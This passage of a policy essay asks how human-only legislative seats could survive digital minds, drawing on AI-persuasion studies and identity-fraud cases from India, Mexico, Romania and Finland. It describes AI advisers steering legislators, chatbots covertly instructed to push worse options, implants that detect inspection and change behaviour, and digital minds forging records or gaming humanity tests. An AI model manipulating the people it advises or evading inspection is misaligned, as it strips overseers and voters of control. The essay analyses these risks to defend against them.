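A bloc of ten, for example, needs the votes of 41 of the other 91 members. On average 45.5 will agree with it, so it usually wins with votes to spare.

| Members in the bloc | Other members | Others who must agree | Chance that the bloc wins | Chance that reversing the advice changes the result |
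|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 54% | 8% |
| 5 | 96 | 46 | 69% | 39% |
| 10 | 91 | 41 | 85% | 71% |
| 20 | 81 | 31 | 99% | 97% |

The last column is the better measure of power, because a member who voted by coin toss would also be on the winning side 54% of the time. If the bloc wins with probability *p*, a bill passes with probability *p* when the adviser supports it and 1 − *p* when the adviser opposes it. The difference, 2*p* − 1, measures the adviser's effect on the whole chamber, as deference measures its effect on one member. A fifth of the members can therefore give an adviser almost complete control of the chamber.

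They don't have to obey the adviser every time. If all twenty voted as Grace does, with a deference of 0.75, it would still get its way about 94% of the time.

Enlarging the chamber would not stop a small bloc from dominating it. In 1946 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose showed that if the other members vote at random, the bloc needed to dominate an assembly grows only with the square root of the assembly's size. A bloc of about 68 in a chamber of 1,001 members would have as much power as a bloc of 20 in a chamber of 101.

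### What party discipline changes

The table is based on random voting, which is not how real legislators vote. Strict party discipline makes a bloc either far weaker or slightly stronger than the table shows. If the other 81 members always follow their party whips and 55 of them support the government, it has a majority without the bloc, and the adviser has no power. If 45 support the government and 36 the opposition, the bloc decides every vote on which the parties disagree.

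The bloc's members might also belong to parties. If their whips insist that they vote a certain way, the adviser's opinion counts only when it changes the whips' minds, so the adviser would matter mainly on free votes and technical amendments that no party cares much about.

Party discipline is more dangerous when the party leader trusts an AI adviser. If a leader who controlled a 51-vote majority always followed the adviser's recommendations, the adviser would in effect control the chamber, even though only one person was using it. Any rule about AI advisers should apply to leaders and whips first.

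### Limiting how many members use one system

A chamber could cap the number of members who take voting advice from any one system. With a cap of five, reversing one system's recommendations would change 39% of results in the coin-tossing chamber, compared with 97% if twenty members followed it.

A cap would force some members to use a worse adviser, but the chamber might still make fewer mistakes. Suppose the best adviser correctly judges whether a clause would cut hospital funding 90% of the time, and five others each do so 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of the five will be right 94% of the time.

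Different AI advisers' mistakes would not be fully independent, because a few companies build the most capable models and many products with different names run on the same one. A cap on how many members one AI may advise would therefore have to apply to the underlying model rather than the brand. With a cap of five, a chamber of 101 members would need at least 21 models if everyone wanted advice, and there may not be 21 good ones.

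Personal AI advisers can still share the same biases and errors. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that reflects their values and votes on legislation for them. AI Frontiers describes a similar legislature of millions of AI proxies, but warns that it would fail if the proxies were biased towards the views of the company that built them. If the proxies all ran on one company's model, they could make the same mistake at once even if they had different owners.

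Members could also break a cap in private. It would be easier to require any member who uses an AI adviser to consult a second one from another developer and see where the two disagree. The chamber could also stagger software updates, so that a faulty or malicious update would reach a few members before the rest.

### How well AI systems persuade people

Human voters and seat-holders would still talk to digital minds, which might persuade them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns that have tried using AI to text voters, sometimes to change their minds.

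In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

The AI systems' advantage came mainly from speed. They averaged about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted an AI system to short messages at human writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

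When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. A shift of two points is small but could decide a close seat. In New Zealand's election last month, Labour won the Wairarapa electorate by 81 votes.

Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas the single open conversation moved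 it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in real politics.

This is reassuring about an all-human electorate, but less so about the people it elects. A voter may rarely mention economic policy to a chatbot, but Grace asks hers about every bill and wants to hear its opinion, so it has a chance to influence her each time.

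*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on advice that is closer to her situation. In it, 233 people made financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some consulted a neutral AI adviser, while others unknowingly consulted one instructed to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the hidden instructions shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, yet at least 79% of participants in those scenarios called the manipulative advisers helpful. The shift would probably be smaller among legislators, who have staff and opponents to correct them, but a seat-holder's satisfaction with her adviser would still be poor evidence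 that its advice served her interests.

Telling people an AI system's purpose reduces its influence on them more than telling them that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested persuasive chatbots on 60 British policy issues. A simple AI label had little effect. When participants first saw a card with the chatbot's purpose and exact instructions, the chatbot became less persuasive on every issue, by an estimated two points or more. A chamber could require every AI adviser to show seat-holders its full instructions, but this would not reveal a bias that came from the model's training.

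Developers might influence a chamber through such biases without openly arguing for anything. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies could give one side an advantage in political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. If each party used a different company's model, the choice of supplier could affect who won the argument.

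### Front persons in India's village councils

A seat-holder might also do as she is told without being persuaded. India has had this problem since 1993, when a constitutional amendment reserved for women at least a third of the seats on village councils and a third of the council head posts. Many states have since raised the share to half, and about 1.5 million women now sit on local councils. But in some villages, the elected woman signs the papers while her husband runs the meetings and makes the decisions. Indians call such a man a *sarpanch pati*, or village head's husband.

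In 2023 the country's Supreme Court declined to address the practice and left it to the government. A committee set up by the Ministry of Panchayati Raj, which oversees local councils, reported in 2025. It found proxy leadership most common in northern states and recommended "exemplary penalties" for proven cases. It also proposed ombudspersons to take confidential complaints, public swearing-in ceremonies, better training, and AI systems to answer women's questions about law and administration in their own languages. The AI systems might free a council head from relying on her husband, but if she accepted every answer, she would be in Grace's position.

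The seats have still made a difference. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo (2004) studied 265 village councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. Officials had chosen at random which councils must have a woman as head, so any systematic difference between those councils and the others was probably due to the reservation. Women in both states complained more than men about drinking water. In West Bengal, reserved councils had built or repaired about 24 drinking-water facilities on average, compared with 15 in unreserved ones. In Rajasthan the figures were about 7 and 5. Roads improved in reserved councils in West Bengal, where women also wanted them, but not in Rajasthan, where they were mainly a male concern.

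These are averages, so some of the women could still have been front persons. If half of the women heads in West Bengal had been fronts who changed nothing, the other half would have had to add about 18 facilities each to produce the average increase of nine. The averages also don't show who made each decision. A husband might have paid more attention to water because women now brought their complaints to his house.

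That also limits what we can learn about digital minds from the village councils. A husband who decides for his wife uses the same water supply as she does, and the neighbours usually know what he is doing. A digital mind that controlled a seat-holder would not depend on that water supply, could be anywhere in the world, and could control twenty other seat-holders in the same way. Colombian voters at least knew that the candidates for Gaitana IA planned to follow a digital platform.

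### Whether nominal seats are worth having

A front person can start making her own decisions. A woman who heads a village council may at first sign whatever her husband gives her and later run the council herself. Lori Beaman and colleagues (2009) found that women were more likely to stand for and win unreserved seats in villages where the head's post had been reserved for women at the previous two elections. Reserving a seat for humans gives a front person a vote, which she could cast against the digital mind's wishes, especially if a bill threatened her own health or her children's.

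But a seat that a human holds in name only can also do harm. Suppose a digital majority wants to cut the budget for clean air and needs the consent of the human chamber. If it controls enough seat-holders, it can get that consent and then tell everyone that humans agreed. Without the chamber, humans would still lose the vote, but everyone could see that they had been outvoted.

If a human member takes orders from a digital mind, the harm depends on what the human-only seats are for. If they exist to protect bodily needs, she still offers some protection, because she has those needs herself and would probably refuse some orders. If they exist to keep some judgement independent of AI developers, a member who obeys a developer's system is worse than an empty seat, because she gives the developer a vote.

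Voting rules can make front persons less useful. In the coin-tossing chamber, twenty front persons under one controller would win 99% of ordinary votes. If giving up a human protection required two-thirds of the chamber, or 68 votes, they would need 48 of the other 81 members and would win only about 6% of the time. But a two-thirds rule also lets any 34 members block a measure, so it should apply only to giving up protections, not to creating or strengthening them.

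The chamber could also hold those few votes in secret, so that a controller could not check whether a front person had obeyed. Italy's parliament voted in secret on most final bills until 1988, and governments regularly lost votes to rebels in their own parties. Secrecy would also stop voters from checking on their representatives, so a chamber should not use it for ordinary bills. Secrecy would fail if the controller could see through the front person's eyes or read her implant, so she would have to leave her devices outside, except for any she needs to vote.

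## False claims to a human seat, and how to check them

A front person is human, so she will pass any test of who is human. Such tests can catch only claimants who are ineligible themselves. Nobody has yet had a reason to lie about being human to win office, but candidates and parties have cheated to win places reserved for women, castes and minorities. They have made false declarations, forged papers, handed the seat over after the election, and set up or taken over the organisation that speaks for the group.

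### False declarations in Oaxaca

Mexican parties must nominate as many women as men. For the 2018 municipal elections in the state of Oaxaca, the electoral institute let trans women count as women on their own declaration. It did the same for *muxes*, people from one region of the state who are born male and grow up with a feminine identity. In April the institute found that some parties' lists had too few women and gave those parties five days to correct them. Some parties re-registered the same men as women.

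Representatives of trans groups complained that the parties had usurped their identity. The federal electoral tribunal (TEPJF) examined 17 of these candidates in *SUP-JDC-304/2018 y acumulados* (2018). Each was standing to head a municipal council or as a substitute for someone who was. Ten days before the vote, the tribunal cancelled 15 of the candidacies and upheld the other two.

The TEPJF held that a declaration is normally enough and that officials may question it only when there is clear evidence of bad faith. It did not ask for medical evidence. The parties' own paperwork showed that the 15 had first registered as men and changed only after the institute's warning. The other two had declared themselves women from the start. One judge dissented about those two.

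The ruling did not end the practice. Rodríguez Fuentes (2025), in *La autoadscripción calificada en acciones afirmativas LGBTTTIQA+*, counts eight men who registered as women to run for mayor in Michoacán in 2024. Opponents took only one of them to court, the mayor-elect of Charapan, who had campaigned as a man throughout. The other seven kept their posts. In *SUP-REC-1153/2024* (2024), drafted by the judge who had dissented in 2018, the TEPJF declared the mayor-elect ineligible almost three months after he won. It said that other parties may rebut a declaration as long as their evidence is not discriminatory.

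Rodríguez Fuentes wants candidates for places reserved for sexual minorities to show a link to the community, such as past activism. Mexico already requires INE, its national electoral institute, to verify that candidates for Indigenous places have such a link. Opponents say nobody should have to prove their sexuality or gender to an official. Having a link to a community is also different from belonging to it. In *SUP-REC-6462/2024* (2024), an activist challenged a federal deputy who held a place reserved for sexual minorities but had voted against same-sex marriage in her state's congress. The TEPJF held that her vote did not disprove her declaration. By the same reasoning, a vote to cut the budget for clean air would not disprove a legislator's claim to be human.

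Officials can apply the lesson from Oaxaca to human seats by comparing a claimant's current account of itself with accounts given before it had anything to gain. If a company registered a system for tax purposes as commercial software, and the system later applies to the human roll as the upload of a dead citizen, officials have good reason to doubt the claim. This check costs little and doesn't require examining anyone's body. But it can't catch a digital mind that someone made for the election and gave a consistent story from its first day.

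### Handing the seat to a substitute

Each candidate for Mexico's Congress runs with a substitute, who takes over if the elected member leaves. After the 2009 election, a group of women deputies gave up their seats almost at once to male substitutes, several of whom were their husbands or brothers. The women became known as *Juanitas*, after a male politician nicknamed Juanito who had agreed to run in a Mexico City district that year and step aside for a woman if he won.

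Sources disagree on how many of these deputies there were. Mexico News Daily's *How have women risen to the top of Mexican politics?* gives eight. Vidal's *The Mexican 'Propietario' and 'Suplente' system* gives 13, citing the newspaper Milenio, and *When Informality Advantages Women* (2016) gives 16. Women from several parties told the deputies that nobody could legally force them to resign, and put signs reading "this seat reserved for a woman" on chairs in the chamber. According to *When Informality Advantages Women*, all but one resigned anyway, and her party then shut her out.

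A bill requiring each candidate's substitute to be of the same sex as the candidate passed Mexico's lower house in April 2011 but not the Senate. That November, the electoral tribunal imposed the rule for candidates who counted towards the 40% gender quota, and it repeated the rule in an order before the next election (TEPJF, 2012). Congress wrote a similar rule into law in 2014.

The TEPJF credits its 2011 ruling with eradicating the practice. Women's share of seats in the lower house rose from 27.6% in 2009 to about 37% in 2012, but the ruling also closed a loophole in the quota, so the new rule on substitutes doesn't explain the whole increase. The practice returned at state level in 2018, when 26 women elected as councillors and 10 elected as state deputies in Chiapas resigned to make way for men, according to Mexico News Daily's *36 women resign from office in Chiapas*. The state's electoral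 authority said it would not let the parties break the parity rules. LatinNews' *Despite gender parity female politicians continue to face challenges* reports a later count of 67. Rosado Toledo and Pérez Cárdenas discuss these resignations alongside the Oaxaca candidacies from the same election season.

A human chamber could have the same problem if its statute tested candidates but not their substitutes. A human could win the seat, resign on the second day, and pass it to a digital mind. The test should apply to everyone who takes the seat, even temporarily, and to anyone who votes on a member's behalf. If every eligible substitute resigns, as might happen under pressure like that in Chiapas, the seat should be filled by a by-election among human candidates, not by the next name on a general list.

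### Forged certificates in India

India reserves some seats in parliament, university places and government jobs for members of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. Claimants prove membership with a certificate, and many people have obtained false ones. The Supreme Court of India (2019) called this an "endemic problem".

The court decided the leading case, *Kumari Madhuri Patil v. Additional Commissioner*, on 2 September 1994. Two sisters had sought college places as members of the Mahadeo Koli tribe, although their family's school records listed a different group. The judges ordered states to set up scrutiny committees of three officials to check certificates. Each committee has its own police investigators, who visit the family's home and place of origin, inspect school and birth records, and interview relatives. If the claim is to membership of a tribe, they also ask about customs such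 as marriage and funeral rites. A later order in the case, reproduced on Indian Kanoon, an online collection of Indian judgments, added a researcher or welfare officer to the investigations.

Maharashtra, where the sisters lived, put the procedure into a statute in 2000. According to Court Kutchehry, the statute also made using a false certificate an offence and let the state take back whatever the holder had gained.

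The committees made forgery riskier, but they can be slow, and people often take up a post before anyone checks their papers. In one case on Indian Kanoon, a clerk was appointed to a reserved post in March 1992 on condition that a committee verified her certificate, but her employer did not send it to one until February 1994. A delay like that would use up almost half of a four-year term in a legislature.

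Navneet Rana's case took longer. In 2019 she won a seat reserved for Scheduled Castes in the lower house of India's parliament. A scrutiny committee had validated her caste certificate, but in 2021 the Bombay High Court cancelled it, finding that she had obtained it by fraud. The Supreme Court suspended that decision and overturned it on 4 April 2024, so her right to the seat was settled only near the end of her five-year term. The Supreme Court of India (2024) called the High Court's review a "roving inquiry" that it should not have made. According to the official report of the case, weighing the evidence is the committee's job, and a court should interfere only if a finding is perverse.

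Indian committees may also rely on a certificate already given to a close blood relative. This saves work and avoids placing two sisters in different tribes. But one false certificate can then support many more. Under a judgment published by RawLaw (2026), committees must therefore check that the relative's certificate is genuine and that officials granted it after a proper inquiry.

Where the law bases eligibility for the human roll on descent, one digital mind with a forged birth record could create "children" whose papers were all in order. Forgery would be easy for such a mind, so officials should ignore the document a claimant presents and check the original entry in the hospital's or registrar's files. If those files are electronic, they also need protection from hackers, for example by keeping dated copies offline.

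### Control of the certifying body in Romania

Romania has "among the most extensive" systems of reserved seats, with places for 18 minorities, according to King and Marian in *Minority Representation and Reserved Legislative Seats in Romania*. Under the rule quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Grosaru v. Romania*, an organisation representing a minority got a seat in the lower house without winning a normal contest if its vote was at least 5% of the average needed to elect a deputy. People outside the minority could also vote for it.

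Carstocea's *Ethno-business* explains how easily outsiders could use this system. Any three people could found an organisation, declare that it represented a minority, and stand for election. A former leader of a coal miners' union set one up for the Macedonian minority a few months before the 2000 election and won the seat, although he admitted having no connection with the language or culture. In 2004 seven organisations competed to represent fewer than 3,500 Italians. State funding for each minority went to whichever organisation won its seat, with little control over how it was spent. According to one explanation Carstocea reports, governments put up with this because the minority deputies reliably voted for whoever was in power.

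The Italian seat also led to a lawsuit. In 2000 it went to a candidate with fewer than 3,000 votes, all from one district, rather than to Mircea Grosaru, who had more votes spread across the country. Grosaru complained to the central electoral office and then to a parliamentary commission. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 that neither offered a firm guarantee of fairness, because their members came from other parties that might have had their own interests. According to the Council of Europe's *Grosaru v. Romania*, a law passed in 2015 now gives each seat to the organisation with the most votes nationally.

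That settled how to count the votes, but Romania had also tightened its rules on who could compete for them. New organisations now needed a government certificate of "public utility" and had to list a substantial share of the minority as members, while organisations already in parliament were exempt. By then Grosaru's own association held the Italian seat. In *Cegolea v. Romania* (2020), the same European court found that these rules had discriminated against a rival Italian candidate whom the government had refused a certificate. The reform made it harder for three strangers to invent a minority organisation, but it also protected the organisations that already held seats.

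A country might similarly let associations of humans nominate candidates for human seats, or let clinics certify that their uploads are faithful. If three humans could found an association, a digital mind could hire three people to found one. If existing associations decided which new ones to recognise, a digital mind that gained control of one early could use it to keep new ones out. A clinic would have a motive to certify failed uploads as faithful, because nobody would pay for an upload it had declared a failure. None of these bodies should decide alone who is eligible.

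### What each check proves

| Check | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Birth and population records | A human with this identity was born and has no recorded death | Whether the claimant is that human |
| Medical examination | A living human body is in the room | Who directs it |
| Genetic test | The sample came from a human, or from a particular human | Whether the sample is the claimant's, unless an official takes it |
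| Brain imaging | The claimant has a working brain, and where any large implants are | Whose decisions the brain carries out |
| Device inspection | What software a device was running, and who held its keys | What it will run on the day of a vote |
| Personhood credential | An issuer once checked that the holder was human | Who is using the credential now |

Most of these checks show that a living human is present, not who directs that human. Only device inspection can help detect outside control, and only if that control goes through a device. It would help against a digitally directed human body but not against a threat or a bribe.

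Birth records are easy to check, but an impostor can use someone else's. Undercover officers of London's Metropolitan Police used the identities of at least 42 dead children, relying on real birth certificates to pass checks. Linking birth and death registers prevents this only if both are complete. If a claimant has no birth record, officials could accept sworn statements from people who have known the claimant since childhood.

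A medical examination is harder to fake, and a doctor can confirm in a few minutes that a claimant is a living human. This makes it the best single check for seats that protect bodily needs. The doctor would also have to check the claimant against a photograph or fingerprint already on the roll, because the examination would not identify her.

Genetic tests distinguish human from non-human tissue very well, but they are less reliable at showing that a claimant is the person in an old record. In 2002, a DNA test wrongly indicated that Lydia Fairchild, who was applying for state benefits in Washington, was not the mother of her own children. She had two sets of cells with different DNA, probably because two embryos had fused before she was born. Someone who has had a bone marrow transplant may have the donor's DNA in their blood. A DNA test could correctly identify either person as human but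 fail to match them to an earlier record.

A genetic test can be accurate without settling who is eligible, as sex testing in sport has shown. At the 1996 Olympics, officials screened 3,387 women for a gene usually found on the Y chromosome and correctly detected it in eight. Further examination showed that most of the eight had a condition that made their bodies insensitive to male hormones, and all eight were allowed to compete. The International Olympic Committee stopped routine testing in 1999, although some sports have since brought genetic tests back.

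Brain imaging can show whether someone's skull contains a living brain, but it is much worse at detecting a mind. In a 2024 study of people with brain injuries, researchers asked patients to imagine actions such as playing tennis while a scanner or electrodes recorded their brain activity. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to instructions at the bedside, 60 showed signs of following them in their heads. But only 43 of the 112 patients who could visibly follow instructions showed the same signs, so the test missed most of the people known to be conscious. MRI scanners can also heat or move some implants, so a scan might not be safe for Tomas.

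A device might work differently while it is being inspected. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A memory implant could likewise detect an inspection and change what it does until the inspection ends. Unannounced inspections would help, as would comparing the device's software with a copy inspectors had already studied, but neither would be much use unless someone understood the software well enough to predict what it would do in a new situation.

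### Personhood credentials

In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a way for people to prove online that they are human. An issuer such as a government checks the applicant, perhaps in person or from a passport, and gives them a "personhood credential" to keep on a phone. The phone can then use cryptography to show a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is.

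The proposal has two main requirements. An issuer may give each person only one credential, so that nobody can pose as several people. The holder must use a different pseudonym on each website, so that the websites and the issuer can't link the person's activities, even by working together. According to the proposal, this can work because AI systems can't yet pass for humans offline or break the best cryptography.

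Voters for human seats could use such a credential to show that they were on the human roll without revealing who they were, but could not use it to vote twice. It would be less useful for candidates, who have to be public. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people could lose, sell or lend their credentials. Issuers could require holders to renew them in person, but someone who had sold a credential could renew it and hand it back to the buyer.

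In December 2026 there is still no system that most people use to prove they are human online. The largest private one is World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It had scanned the irises of more than 15 million people by the end of 2025. Several countries have restricted it. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred it from paying people for scans, because people who needed the money might not consent freely. People have also traded World's credentials on a black market, which is the weakness that would matter most in an election.

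Governments are building something similar. EU law requires every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet can confirm a single fact, such as that its holder is over 18, and a state could presumably add membership of a human roll. But in 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the planned design would let services and issuers link a person's uses of the wallet, so it would not meet the second of Adler and colleagues' requirements, which is a serious defect for a secret ballot.

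### How many eligible people a good test would bar

Suppose that 1,000 people want to stand for human seats and 20 of them are ineligible. A test catches 95% of the ineligible candidates and wrongly fails 3% of the eligible ones. It would fail 19 of the 20 ineligible candidates and about 29 of the 980 eligible ones, so about 60% of those who fail would be eligible.

The result gets worse if cheating is rarer. If only two of the 1,000 candidates were ineligible, the same test would catch both about 90% of the time, but it would still fail about 30 eligible candidates. More than nine in ten of those barred would be eligible.

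A second test would help, depending on how officials combined the results. The table assumes that the second test is as accurate as the first and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Ineligible candidates barred, out of 20 | Eligible candidates barred, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar anyone who fails a single test | 19 | 29 |
| Bar only those who fail both tests | 18 | 1 |
| Bar anyone who fails either test | 20 | 58 |

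Requiring two failures is much fairer, and it lets through only one more ineligible candidate on average. In practice, the tests would often be wrong for the same reason. An implant that distorts one brain scan may distort a second, so the second test should be of a different kind, such as a search of birth records.

The mistakes would also fall unevenly. If all 29 eligible people who failed were among 100 candidates with implants, the test would bar nearly three in ten of that group and no other eligible candidates. Publishing only the overall figure of 3% would hide this, so the authority should also publish separate rates for people with implants, transplants or missing records.

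Finally, an organisation could enter many ineligible candidates. If 20 candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass. The 95% figure is also based on past cheats. Future cheats would study the test, and a digital mind could practise on a copy of the equipment until it found a method that worked.

### The value of a seat

Carstocea's examples suggest that people cheat more when the reward is larger. In neighbouring Hungary, the state paid schools extra to teach minority languages. One village school board encouraged all 220 pupils to declare German origin, although only ten had done so at the start of the year. Nationally, primary pupils enrolled in German-minority programmes outnumbered the country's Germans of all ages by 8,000.

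A would-be cheat can work out roughly whether an attempt is worthwhile:

*pV* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Here *p* is the chance of passing the test, *V* is the value of the seat, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and *F* is the penalty for getting caught. If the seat is worth $10 million to a company and the chance of passing is 5%, it is worth spending up to $500,000 on an attempt when there is no penalty. A fine of $500,000 would lower that limit to $25,000. A better test also helps, but if human seats came with a veto over every bill, *V* could be in the billions and no realistic test would deter everyone.

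The fine works only if the state can collect it from whoever paid for the attempt, who may be in another country. The state could require each candidate to post a deposit, but one large enough to deter a company would exclude most humans. Reducing the value of the seats would be more reliable. The state could do this by limiting their powers to matters of bodily need, or by giving seat-holders no control over public money.

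Stricter tests make it more expensive to fake being human. Once a convincing forgery costs more than hiring an eligible human to take orders, further spending on DNA tests and brain scans will barely reduce the number of seats that digital minds control. The money would be better spent on investigating payments to seat-holders.

### The privacy cost

Stricter tests require candidates to give up more private information. A genome reveals a person's risk of some diseases and partly reveals the risks of relatives who are not standing for office. A brain scan can show a tumour that the candidate did not know about, and a device inspector might read a legislator's recorded thoughts. In the Oaxaca ruling, the TEPJF described medical, psychological and genetic proof of gender as discriminatory, costly and inaccessible. Some of that criticism also applies to proof of humanity, especially for people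 who have already spent years explaining their bodies to officials.

Stored data also creates a risk that lasts long after the test. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen 5.6 million people's fingerprints from its personnel office. Victims can't change their fingerprints the way they would change a stolen password. Theft of future brain scans would be worse. Today's hospital scans are far too coarse to copy anyone's mind, but a scan fine enough to find every artificial neuron might also give a thief much of what is needed to make an upload of the legislator.

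Officials can avoid some of this by recording only whether a candidate passed and destroying the sample after the time for appeals, but then nobody could re-examine an old result if a fraud came to light. For DNA, a reasonable compromise would be to have an independent laboratory keep a sealed sample until the member's term ends, but I would not keep detailed brain scans at all.

Privacy is also a reason to test fewer people. Voters should need only an entry on the human roll and a way to show it is theirs. Candidates and their substitutes could have a short medical examination before the ballot, because Rana's case and the Charapan ruling show how disruptive it is to question someone's eligibility after they win. Officials should ask for a genetic test or a brain scan only when they have specific evidence of fraud, such as a birth record that belongs to a dead child. Device inspections,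 however, should be routine for any seat-holder who relies on software when voting.

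## Who decides disputed cases, and a full clause tested on eight claimants

Somebody has to order these tests, weigh conflicting results and tell claimants when they have failed. A country could give that job to the human chamber, an electoral commission, the courts, or a panel of humans and digital minds. The choice matters most in cases that no test can settle, such as Ana's upload, because whoever decides them is in effect writing the definition.

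### Leaving it to the chamber: *Powell v. McCormack*

The US Constitution makes each house of Congress the judge of its own members' qualifications. The leading case on the limits of that power is the US Supreme Court's *Powell v. McCormack* (1969).

In November 1966, voters in New York re-elected Adam Clayton Powell, Jr. to the House of Representatives. A House inquiry had concluded that he deceived officials about travel expenses, and had found strong evidence of illegal salary payments to his wife. When the new House met, he had to stand aside while everyone else took the oath. A committee of nine members, all lawyers, found that he met the Constitution's requirements on age, citizenship and residence but had misused public money. It recommended seating him with a $40,000 fine. The House instead voted 307 to 116 to exclude him.

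The Supreme Court held that the House had no power to do this, because it could judge only the qualifications listed in the Constitution, and Powell met them all. The Constitution lets a house expel a member, but only by a two-thirds vote. The vote to exclude Powell had exceeded two-thirds, but the Speaker had told members that a simple majority was enough, and the judges refused to guess how they would have voted on expulsion. An earlier vote, to replace the committee's penalties with exclusion, had passed by 248 to 176, short of two-thirds.

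Under the same principle, a majority in a human chamber could not exclude Tomas for having too many implants or Grace for trusting her AI adviser, unless the constitution made either a ground for exclusion. But *Powell* is much less help to someone whose humanity is in dispute, because if the constitution requires members to be human, being human is one of the listed qualifications. Justice William O. Douglas, concurring, wrote that the House is the sole judge of whether a member meets those qualifications. The majority left open whether a court could review such a finding. Fifty-one members out of 100 might therefore declare, as a finding of fact, that a rival's brain was too artificial to be human.

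A law review note quoted in the judgment points out that a house deciding such a case is in effect a party to it. The remedy also came too late for Powell's voters. The Supreme Court ruled in June 1969, after the Congress that had excluded him was over, and his district had gone without a representative for that entire Congress. Britain's House of Commons handed disputed elections to judges in 1868, partly because its own committees had a reputation for partisanship.

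### The Sámi Parliament's electoral roll

Finland has argued for three decades over who may join a roll of this kind. The Sámi are an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia's Kola Peninsula. About 10,000 live in Finland, where they elect a 21-member Sámi Parliament that looks after their languages and culture. Finnish authorities must negotiate with it on matters such as land use and mining, but it has no veto.

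Under a 1995 act, people who wanted to vote for the Sámi Parliament had to consider themselves Sámi and also meet one of three conditions. The first was that they, a parent or a grandparent had learned Sámi as a first language. The second was descent from someone listed as a "mountain, forest or fishing Lapp" in an old land, tax or population register. The third was that a parent had been, or could have been, on the electoral roll. The Sámi Parliament never accepted the second condition, and it regards the old registers as evidence of how a family made its living, not of its ethnicity. The Saami Council's *Statement on the Reform of the Sámi Parliament Act* adds that tax records had classed some Finns and settlers as Lapps too.

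If the Sámi Parliament's election committee rejected an applicant, the applicant could appeal to the parliament's executive board and then to Finland's Supreme Administrative Court. In 2011 the court began to enrol people whom both the committee and the board had turned down. On 30 September 2015 it decided 182 appeals and enrolled 93 people. In most cases it relied on an "overall consideration", which included how strongly the applicant felt Sámi, and did not require any of the three conditions.

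*Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (UN Human Rights Committee, 2019) concerns a complaint by Tiina Sanila-Aikio, then president of the Sámi Parliament. She described two siblings with the same family history who got opposite results because they had described their Sámi identity differently. She also said the court had given Sámi officials three to five working days to respond to almost 200 appeals, and that the new voters had probably decided at least two seats. She accepted that a court should be able to review the Sámi Parliament's decisions, but only for arbitrariness or discrimination, and the court had found neither in any of the 93 cases.

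The UN Human Rights Committee agreed that Finland had violated her political rights. It held that the court had departed from the agreed reading of the act and had not used reasonable and objective criteria. One committee member, Olivier de Frouville, noted a claim that enrolment by self-identification could let in 512,000 people, about fifty times the number of Sámi in Finland.

The court had some excuse, because in 2011 it relied on advice from another UN body. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination had told Finland in 2009 that its approach was "too restrictive". In 2012 the same committee said the court had given too little weight to Sámi self-determination. It later found that Finland had violated Sámi political rights, as Mac Dougall (2022) reported in *UN finds Finland violated political rights of indigenous Sámi people*.

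Before the Sámi Parliament's 2023 election, its officials left nearly 70 people off the electoral roll although the court had ruled in their favour. In 2024 the court ordered the Parliament to enrol 72 people and repeat the election. According to The Barents Observer (2024), one of those left off was Kari Kyrö, a member of the Sámi Parliament from 2020 to 2023. The Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland's *Reprimands to the Sámi Parliament and its Executive Board and legal secretary* (2026) concludes that the exclusions were unlawful. It treats the exclusions as less blameworthy because the officials had relied on the UN's recommendations and the court had since changed its interpretation.

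Finland's national parliament changed the act on 19 June 2025, by 150 votes to 27, and removed the condition about old registers. Eligibility now depends on whether a person, or their parent, grandparent or great-grandparent, has or had a Sámi language as a mother tongue, according to Jusoor Post's *Finnish MPs agree more rights for indigenous Sami parliament*. An independent board now hears appeals instead of the Sámi Parliament's executive board, and the Supreme Administrative Court hears a case only if it grants permission. Eye on the Arctic's *Finland’s Sámi Parliament Act reform clears key hurdle* explains that the roll now determines only who may vote and stand for election, not who is Sámi.

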